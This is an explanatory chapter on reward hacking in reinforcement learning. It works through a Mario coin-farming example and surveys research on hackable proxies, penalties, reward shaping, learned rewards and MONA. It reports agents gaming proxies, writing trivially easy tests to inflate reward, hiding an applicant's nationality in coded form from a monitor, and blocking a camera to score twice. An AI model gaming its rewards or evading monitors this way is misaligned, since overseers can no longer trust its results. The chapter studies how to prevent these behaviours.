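A bonus of 500 stops working as soon as the agent can act at random. Suppose the agent makes Mario jump until five steps are left, then picks one of its two buttons with equal chances. Half of its runs earn 895 and half earn 400, an average of 647.5. That is more than the 500 it would earn by walking at once, but the agent finishes only half the time.

A bigger bonus doesn't cure this. If $p$ is the chance that Mario sets off in time, the average proxy return is $400 + (B-5)p$, which is higher than $B$ whenever

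$$p > \frac{B-400}{B-5}.$$

The fraction is below 1 for every finite bonus, so some policy always earns more than walking at once and sometimes fails to finish.

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy has this weakness, and their proof relies on *visit counts*. The visit count $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ during a run, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The expected return is then a weighted sum of visit counts, and the weights are the rewards:

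$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

In the coin level, the proxy return is the number of jumps under the block plus $B$ times the number of flag touches, and the true return is the number of flag touches. The agent that chooses at random averages 397.5 jumps and half a flag touch, so with $B = 500$ its average proxy return is again $397.5 + 250 = 647.5$.

Because the sum is linear, a graph can replace most of the algebra. Each policy is a point, with jumps on the horizontal axis and flag touches on the vertical axis. Policies with the same true return lie on a horizontal line, and policies with the same proxy return lie on a sloping line, along which $B$ extra coins make up for one missing flag touch. The two lines through any policy divide the area around it into four wedges. In one wedge, every point has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than that policy. If the agent's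 policies fill the area around the point, some of them lie in this wedge, and the proxy is hackable. Raising the bonus flattens the sloping line, but no finite bonus makes it horizontal.

A full game needs a plot with a great many dimensions, where flat surfaces replace the lines, but the same reasoning applies. Unless the two surfaces coincide, there is a wedge between them. If they coincide around one policy, linearity makes them coincide everywhere, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

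*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without using this linearity, by considering small changes to a policy. Either a small change to some policy raises one return and lowers the other, or the two returns rise and fall together everywhere and therefore rank all policies alike.

### The exceptions

The theorem covers all policies that choose an action, possibly at random, based only on the current situation. Across that whole set, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same return, or if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. (The exception is when the true reward is constant, because then nothing can lower it.) A constant proxy is safe, but it gives the agent nothing to learn from. The right ranking would be ideal, though a designer who could write a proxy with that ranking would have little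 need for a stand-in.

The remaining option is to limit the agent's policies, but some natural limits don't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose return is close to the best, or only policies that nearly always press the same button in the same situation. Both sets still contain a small region in which every probability can change slightly in any direction, which is enough for the proof to work.

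For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues concluded that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as the list includes at least two different sets of visit counts. The three policies in the table form a finite list, and so do all the policies that never choose at random, provided the game has finitely many situations and actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* slightly corrects this result by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and a non-constant proxy can then only put the two policies in the right order or the wrong one.

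Such a proxy may exist but be hard to recognise. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for the attic and the bedroom only is unhackable if the robot makes a fixed choice of which rooms to clean. A reward for the attic only is hackable, because cleaning the attic then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. The first reward also becomes hackable if the robot can choose rooms at random. Cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom half the time earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5.

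### A hackable proxy may never be hacked

The theorem proves only that a bad pair of policies exists. Training may never move from one to the other, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their test also counts policies with a low proxy return and a very high true return, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. They give the example that an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. They worry more about simple policies of this kind, because an agent might find one early and lead its designers to trust the proxy. In the coin level, walking at once is one such policy, with a proxy return of only 10 and a perfect true return.

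The test also doesn't measure the size of the loss. With a bonus of 500, an agent can finish as few as 21 per cent of its runs and still earn more than one that walks at once. With a bonus of a million, it has to finish more than 99.96 per cent of them to do so. Both proxies are hackable, but few designers would worry about the second.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes size into account for a different kind of stand-in, a learned copy of the environment like the imitation of Doom described earlier. Here the reward is correct and the copy's predictions are slightly wrong. Almost any such copy ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round, but there is a limit on how badly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the copy's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most $\delta$, the copy and the real game can't both misjudge a pair by more than

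$$\varepsilon = \frac{\delta\,h\,(h-1)}{1+\delta\,(h-1)}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

With an error of one percentage point and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 0.83 out of a highest possible return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 50 out of 100, so the same small error could matter a great deal to an agent that plans far ahead.

### Comparing the agent with ordinary play

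A test that nearly every proxy fails can't help a designer choose between proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a looser standard, based on how people come up with rewards. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as human driving, and picks a reward that rises and falls with the goal under that behaviour. The reward can stop tracking the goal when training produces behaviour that nobody had in mind.

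Laidlaw and colleagues call the ordinary behaviour the *base policy*. They count a reward as a proxy only if its correlation with the true reward, $r$, is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The first condition excludes rewards that never tracked the goal. Training an agent on the true reward multiplied by −1 would lower the true reward it earns, but people wouldn't call that hacking. The second condition sets a threshold, so a mediocre policy that still beats ordinary behaviour doesn't count as hacking.

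The coin level shows that optimizing a proxy can fail even when the proxy correlates strongly with the true reward. In the version with endless coins, a bonus of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.95 if the base policy is a person who takes ten coins and then walks to the flag. It is this high because the only step that earns any true reward also earns by far the largest proxy reward. Yet the best policy for the proxy stays under the block forever. In the version with the 400-step clock, the best policy for the proxy finishes the level as the person does, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, although the proxy fails the stricter test.

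This standard is easy to meet when the base policy is poor. If the person whose play serves as the base policy finishes one run in a hundred, an agent meets the standard by finishing two in a hundred, even if it farms coins nearly all the time.

### A bound and a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far the true reward can fall when an agent departs from the base policy. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the trained policy spends on action $a$ in situation $s$. These shares are the visit counts, rescaled to add up to 1. Let $\mu_0$ be the same shares for the base policy $\pi_0$. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how different the two are:

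$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1.$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical, and it becomes very large when the agent spends much of its time on something that is rare under the base policy. With $J$ now standing for the average reward per step, and $\sigma$ for how much each reward varies from step to step under the base policy (its standard deviation), the bound is

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

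The proof splits the proxy into a part that correlates with the true reward and a leftover that doesn't. The leftover grows as the correlation weakens. An agent can gain from the leftover only by spending its time differently from the base policy, and the square root is the most it can gain. If the proxy improves by more than that, the true reward must improve too.

A designer can't see the left side of the bound but can train the agent to raise the right side. That means maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty for straying:

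$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the same work, Laidlaw (2025) describes this as staying "in distribution" while improving the proxy.

The bound applies only if the agent never does anything that the base policy never does. Even then, training on the penalised reward may bring no improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but the right side of the bound never rises above zero. An agent trained on the penalised reward would then do best to copy the base policy, which at least avoids reward hacking.

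### Coins and progress in human play

The following example uses invented percentages to test whether coins are a good proxy for progress through a Mario level. The true reward here is progress to the right, because the definition compares rewards step by step. Mario never takes a coin and touches the flag in the same step, so coins would correlate negatively with a reward given only at the flag.

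We can divide play into short moments, each scored 0 or 1 for coins and 0 or 1 for progress. The last three columns show how a person and two trained agents spend their time.

| Moment | Coins | Progress | Person | Farming agent | Running agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario runs through coins | 1 | 1 | 45% | 0% | 90% |
| Mario runs over bare ground | 0 | 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mario stands still | 0 | 0 | 45% | 0% | 0% |
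| Mario jumps under a coin block | 1 | 0 | 5% | 100% | 10% |

For the person, the coin and progress rewards both average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8, so coins look like an excellent proxy for progress. Both agents earn the maximum of 1 coin per moment, so the proxy doesn't distinguish them. But the farming agent makes no progress, while the running agent makes 0.9 per moment.

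The penalty separates the farming agent from the running agent. The farming agent spends all its time on something the person does 5 per cent of the time, so its divergence is $1/0.05 - 1 = 19$. The running agent's divergence is 1. With $\lambda = 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, the results are as follows.

| | Person | Farming agent | Running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins per moment | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Coins minus penalty | 0.5 | −0.31 | 0.7 |
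| Progress guaranteed by the bound | 0.5 | None | 0.75 |
| Actual progress | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

The method works here because people rarely farm coins. If the base policy came from players who love collecting them, the correlation would be weaker and the farming agent would look less unusual.

A simpler penalty would compare button presses instead of time spent, but small differences in button presses can add up. Suppose a person under a block that never runs out of coins jumps again 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves, collecting nine coins on average. An agent that jumps again 99 per cent of the time behaves almost the same way at each landing but collects 99 coins on average. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties based only on choices can't in general guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

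### Experiments with the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in four simulated environments and on a language model. In the traffic environment, a few computer-controlled cars join human drivers at a motorway entrance. The true reward is a short average journey, and the proxy is a high average speed. In the pandemic environment, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In the third environment, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy favours cheap treatment. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, but it can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

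The traffic base policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the pandemic one imitated a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown plans, and the insulin one imitated a conventional insulin controller. The tomato robot's base policy was trained on the true reward, with 10 per cent random actions added. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
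|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on time spent | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every agent did worse than its base policy when trained without a penalty, but better when penalized for spending its time differently from that policy. In the traffic and insulin environments, the penalized agents closed more than four fifths of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic environment, they closed only about a ninth, so staying close to past lockdown plans was safe but gave up most of the possible improvement.

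The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers tuned the training so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, and the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward. A designer without the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. This choice matters a great deal. In the traffic environment, a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Too strong a penalty did much less harm, since five times the best strength gave −1.85, still better than the base policy.

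Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that the original penalty gives a weak guarantee against the worst case. They consider every true reward that would have the assumed correlation with the proxy, find the one under which the agent does worst, and train the agent to do as well as possible under that reward. If $z$ is the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, its true gain is at least

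$$r\,z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}.$$

For the running Mario agent, $z$ and $\chi^2$ are both 1, so the guaranteed gain is 0.8 standard deviations. This raises the guaranteed progress from 0.75 to 0.9, which equals the agent's actual progress.

In tests based on the same five tasks, the agents trained by Liu and colleagues did better in the worst case than agents trained with the original penalty, and were competitive on the true reward. They also found that the original method sometimes let agents do things the base policy never did, because of too little training for the neural network that estimates how unusual each action is. Both methods still require knowing $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they write that nobody yet has a principled way to choose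 it.

Other researchers have used the looser definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its repair method produces rewards that are not hackable under that definition.

### What happened as agents became more capable

The pattern is much older than reinforcement learning. *Goodhart's law* is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people start to optimise it. How far a proxy can be trusted should therefore depend on how hard the agent optimises it, as well as on how good the proxy is. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic experiments on this question.

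They used the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies, and traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, three of the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues later adapted. They wrote nine faulty proxies of three kinds for the four environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Some replaced one quantity with another, such as journey time with speed. One measured the right thing in too small an area, monitoring traffic only near the motorway entrance.

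Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable in four ways. They enlarged the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, trained for longer, let the cars control their acceleration more precisely, and gave the pandemic agent more test results. Larger networks typically earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases there was a sudden fall, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*, at a particular network size.

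The clearest example is the car at the motorway entrance. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the people stuck behind the stopped car never got anywhere. Someone who tested only the small networks would have seen the proxy and the true reward improve together and would have had no reason to expect this.

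The pandemic agent changed in a similar way as its network grew. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital admissions and the average level of restrictions low. But the true reward also included political backlash, and restrictions are unpopular when there are few visible cases.

More capable agents didn't always do worse. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. A few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. In another Riverraid task, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but longer training did, after both rewards had risen at first.

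Pan and colleagues also found that hacking happened even when the proxy had not been poor from the start. Over whole runs, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including cases of hacking. The exception was average speed as a proxy for journey time, where the correlation was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation for the same pair when they compared the rewards step by step under ordinary human driving. The correlation between a proxy and the true reward depends on how the agent behaves, and training changes that behaviour.

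A sudden fall gives little warning, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. Their programs measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. Each program failed on at least one task, where it had less than a 60 per cent chance of rating a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

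*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, when a single setting controls how strongly a system optimises the proxy, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If it rises and then starts to fall, more optimisation won't raise it again. The coin level doesn't have to follow this pattern, because an agent there can improve by changing its policy in many ways, not just by adjusting one setting.

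A designer could stop training before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that decides when to stop, using an estimate of how far apart the stand-in and true rewards are. In small simulated environments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it stopped training so early that it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment.

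## Which changes to the reward, the game or the training prevent it?

Stopping training early leaves the faulty reward in place. A designer can instead change the game, the reward or the way the agent learns. The coin level is small enough to work out the drawbacks of each change.

### Repairing the coin level

If the block gives endless coins, the bonus for reaching the flag is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, Mario never leaves the block. The simplest repair is to limit the block to 20 coins, so that Mario empties it and then walks to the flag. He still wastes 20 steps collecting the coins, and the designer needs access to the game's code to make the change.

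The repair can also fail if the agent can't see how many coins are left. If it has to make the same choice every time Mario lands, jumping forever is worth 8.78 and leaving at once only 6.56, so Mario keeps jumping under an empty block. A designer who can't edit the game might instead reward only the first 20 coins, but this has the same problem unless the screen shows a coin count.

Another repair is to charge for time. Suppose the reward code subtracts 1.2 at every step, so that a jump under the endless block now loses 0.2 overall. Staying forever is then worth $-0.2/0.1 = -2$. Walking to the flag takes five steps, so it is worth

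$$\gamma^4 B - 1.2 \times \frac{1-\gamma^5}{1-\gamma} = 0.6561\,B - 4.914.$$

Suppose there is also a pit beside the block, and a third button makes Mario jump into it. The jump ends the episode after a single penalty.

| Policy | Return, bonus 10 | Return, bonus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the flag | 1.65 | −1.63 |
| Jump under the block forever | −2 | −2 |
| Jump into the pit | −1.2 | −1.2 |

With a bonus of 10, the penalty ends the coin farming, as the designer intended, and Mario heads straight for the flag. With a bonus of 5, every policy has a negative total reward. Falling into the pit gives the least negative total because it stops the penalties soonest, so the agent learns to kill Mario on the first step.

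A charge per step can make finishing the best policy only if the bonus is more than 5.24. When the bonus is 10, any charge between 0.58 and 2.12 works. When it is 5, Mario stays under the block at any charge below 1.11 and jumps into the pit at any charge above it.

The obvious next patch is a penalty for dying. With the bonus at 5 and the charge at 1.2, a penalty of 1 lowers the return from the pit to −2.2, and walking to the flag is the best policy again. But if an enemy beside the flag kills Mario on the last step one time in ten, the return from walking falls to −2.03 and Mario goes back to the block.

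In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran into both kinds of mistake with real games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they subtracted a small penalty when a game ended. The agent never learned to surface, because the extra time it spent shooting enemies underwater more than made up for the penalty. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous temple, the people judging the agent marked it down for dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive.

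### Bonuses that cancel out

Rewarding the agent for progress towards the flag instead of for coins can still lead to reward hacking if moving away from the flag isn't punished. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point.

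In a set of lecture slides, Klassen (2016) illustrates the fault with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal raises the reward for that step to 2, while a step back still gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and if it does this often enough, it earns more than the reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 whenever the agent steps back prevents this, because the round trip then gives −2, as it did before the bonus was added.

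Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this remedy into a general rule in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for more promising situations. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose Mario walks in a loop from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$. With discounting, the three bonuses add up to

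$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(c)-\Phi(b)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(a)-\Phi(c)\bigr] = \gamma^3\Phi(a)-\Phi(a).$$

The potentials of $b$ and $c$ cancel, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Without discounting, the sum is 0. With discounting, a small amount remains, and over endless laps it adds up to $-\Phi(a)$. Any other endless run from $a$ also collects $-\Phi(a)$ in bonuses, so the bonuses shift the return of every policy by the same amount and can't change which policy is best.

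This theorem only rules out raising the total by going round a loop, so single steps of the loop can still earn a bonus. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it is therefore too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns no bonus at all.

Suppose that in the coin level, coins give no reward, the flag gives a reward of 1, and the agent can also step left. One designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step to the right. Another bases the bonus on a potential that is 0 under the block, rises from 1 to 4 over the four positions along the way, and is 0 at the flag.

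| Policy | Return with 1 for each step right | Return with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the flag | 4.75 | 0.66 |
| Step right and left beside the block forever | 5.26 | 0 |
| Walk up to the flag, then step left and right beside it forever | 6.55 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the best policy takes Mario to within one step of the flag and keeps him there. With the potential, stepping right from the block gives a reward of 0.9, and stepping back gives a reward of −1. The step back comes one step later, so discounting reduces its reward to −0.9 and the two cancel.

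The bonus can still make learning much faster. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return available from each situation. In this level, that is 0.66 under the block, rising to 1 at the last position before the flag. With this potential, every correct step earns exactly 0, and a jump under the block immediately loses 0.066. An agent whose value estimates all start at zero therefore learns that "right" is better after one jump. In the original coin level, the flag's reward took five walks to reach the agent's estimate for the first step.

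In practice the potential is a guess, because a designer who knew those values would already have solved the level. Ng, Harada and Russell tested their potential on a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. Potentials of this sort cut learning time substantially.

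The guess can also improve during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) bases the potential on guidance from a model that interprets images, and keeps refining it as the agent learns. A 2012 theorem shows that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes in this way. Bahrpeyma warns that when software replays stored steps, the terms no longer cancel if it updates the potential at the end of a step but not at its start.

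### Where the guarantee stops

The designer has to give every situation that ends the episode a potential of 0. Each step normally takes back the potential that the previous one added, but, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, there is no next step to do this after the final one.

Suppose the flag earns 1 and the potential is the number of coins Mario is holding. If it drops to 0 at the flag, the agent loses there everything the coins had brought in, and its best policy is to walk straight to the flag. If the designer forgets and lets the coins keep their potential at the end, a run that collects $n$ coins first is worth

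$$\gamma^{n+4}\,(1+\gamma n).$$

This is 0.66 with no coins and peaks at 2.32 with eight. Mario now collects eight coins before he finishes, although the designer never meant coins to change the best policy.

Setting the final potential to 0 also has a drawback. In a task where only reaching the goal gives a reward, every run that fails to reach it has the same return, however close the agent came. For this reason, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end, which gives up the guarantee but has a stronger effect on learning speed.

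A more serious limit is that the theorem preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer started with. If a coin is still worth 1 and the flag 10, adding the progress potential doesn't change the returns from staying and walking. Potential-based shaping helps a designer who rewards only the flag instead of the coins and uses the potential to guide the agent there, but not one who regards the coins as part of the task. In the boat race, the designers would likewise have had to stop rewarding the targets. DeepMind gives the points for those targets as an example of shaping that isn't potential-based.

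Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any other kind of bonus can make the agent settle on a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some of these bonuses are still harmless, as the block with 20 coins shows.

### Learning the reward from people's judgements

All of this assumes that someone can write down a correct base reward. When nobody can, a program can estimate one from people's judgements, as OpenAI did for the simulated backflip. Ibarz and colleagues applied the same method to nine Atari games, with clips about 1.7 seconds long. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to give each screen a reward $\hat r$ that would explain the judge's choices, on the assumption that

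$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}},$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total estimated rewards of the two clips. The agent then trained on $\hat r$ and never saw the game's score, which the researchers blacked out on the screen. It also learned from recordings of an expert player. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work for a person.

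The formula converts choices into reward amounts, but these may not be the amounts the designer needs. Suppose a judge compares five jumps under the coin block with a five-step walk to the flag and prefers the walk nine times out of ten. The formula then makes the walk worth $\ln 9 = 2.2$ more than the jumps. If other comparisons have already set the value of a coin at 1, the jumps are worth 5 and the flag is worth 7.2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the flag has to be worth more than 15.24, so the agent stays under the block even though the judge clearly favours finishing. Ibarz and colleagues describe the underlying weakness, which is that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100.

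The researchers normally collected comparisons throughout training and used them to update the reward model. To test the finished models, they took the reward model from a successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the agent found loopholes in the frozen model, and its estimated reward rose dramatically while its actual score collapsed.

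The reward model had learned from clips of its own agent. A new agent can reach situations that those clips never showed, where the reward estimates are unreliable, and training steers it towards behaviour whose reward is overestimated. If the reward model is still being updated, the judge soon sees clips of the exploit and rejects them, which lowers the exploit's estimated reward. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. While it was still being updated, the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the estimated reward rose, especially when the labels contained many mistakes.

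The result probably makes the method look better than it is, because the judge in most of these experiments was a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher game score. Such a judge always recognises an exploit that lowers the score. People can miss exploits, as the example of the robot hand in front of the ball showed, and updating can't correct an error that the judges keep making.

Human judges also introduced faults. In Pong and Breakout, where the player bats a ball with a paddle, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. When they rewarded clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, they created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour.

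Even with the simulated judge, learning the reward usually lowered performance. The agent with the learned reward did better than a similar agent trained on the game's own score in two games and worse in seven. In Seaquest, it scored 500 points, while the other agent scored 12,400. The test was harsh on the learned reward, because the judge's comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's play.

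### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

Updating a reward model is a form of what *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls patching, in which someone notices bad behaviour and changes the reward to stop encouraging it. This works only if someone can recognise the behaviour as bad. Some developers of language models instead permit hacking in the training instructions. The paper's method, also called MONA, is meant to prevent the agent from learning certain hacks, even when nobody could detect them.

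The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent trains only on the reward for its next action, as if the discount factor were 0. To keep it from being short-sighted in what it does, an overseer adds a second reward for how useful each action looks for the future. The agent picks the action that maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing how it turned out. The agent then gains nothing from an early step that sets up a trick for later, unless the overseer approves of that step for its own reasons.

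In the coin level, short-sightedness alone makes the problem worse. Jumping earns 1 now and walking earns 0, so Mario jumps however large the flag bonus is. If the overseer gives an approval of 2 for each step to the right, Mario walks to the flag. The same sort of bonus kept him stepping back and forth in the earlier comparison, but here he ignores all later rewards, so he has no reason to step left to earn the bonus again.

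This method has a weakness: the overseer has to know the route through the level. In World 1-2, Murphy's program got stuck on a ledge where Mario had to turn round to continue. An overseer who approved only of moving right would have left him stuck against the wall.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they checked. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and did much better on the separate tests. In another setting, a language model decided on loan applications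 while a monitor looked for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in coded form and still use it in its decisions.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with another box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original project's published data and adds a small experiment in which a trained classifier supplies the approval.

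| Training | Runs with hacking | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and it mostly failed to do anything useful. An agent that hasn't learned to do the task probably hasn't had time to learn to hack the reward either. Exact approval exists only in toy worlds, so it matters whether inexact approval also prevents hacking. Farquhar and colleagues found that noisy approval can work well, but that hacking can return once approval depends on the results of the agent's actions. An overseer who waits for those results and approves of high rewards is recreating ordinary training.

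MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as coin farming, where each jump earns a reward by itself. In the example above, the overseer's approval prevented the farming by outweighing the coins. The method also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues considered this too great a drawback for the systems of early 2025 and proposed the method for much more capable ones.

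### Discounting doubtful rewards

If agents exploit a learned reward where it is least reliable, training could give the reward less weight there. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, estimates reliability in two ways. Several copies of the agent's value network start from different random settings, and the spread of their estimates for an action measures how little the agent knows about it. Several annotators also rate the same action, and the spread of their ratings measures how unclear the goal is. The larger either spread is, the less the reward counts when the agent chooses actions and learns. Like the penalty for straying from ordinary play, this discourages the agent from chasing high rewards in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't need an example of ordinary play.

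Singha reports that the method led to up to 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking in grid worlds than other methods did. The full study compared it with nine others. When random errors of 10 to 30 per cent were added to the ratings, its safety violations stayed close to zero, while those of the other methods rose steadily. The three annotators were simulated, so the experiments don't show what would happen when real people disagree.

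The method depends on an assumption that Singha states: the error in the reward must be small wherever the uncertainty is small. This assumption fails in the coin level. Three annotators asked whether Mario got a coin will all agree that he did, and the copies of the agent will soon agree as well. If two Q-learning tables start with 0 and 5 as their entries for "jump" and both learn from the same jumps, the gap between them shrinks by 5 per cent each time, and after 100 jumps it is 0.03. By then the agent is almost certain about the value of farming, so a discount based on uncertainty has almost no effect. The method suits rewards that are wrong because data are missing, but it helps much less when the reward rule is precise and well understood but wrong.

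### Testing the reward before trusting it

A designer can also test the evaluator, the code or model that gives the reward, on runs whose quality is already known. For the coin level with a time penalty, three hand-written policies are enough: walk, stay, and jump into the pit. Calculating their returns takes a few minutes and reveals the problem with a bonus of 5 before training starts. Tests of a learned reward would also include runs designed to earn an undeserved reward, such as one where Mario stands next to something that resembles a flagpole. But these tests cover only tricks that somebody has thought of, and it is very unlikely that anyone testing a NetHack agent would have thought of eating a yellow mold to hallucinate the Oracle.

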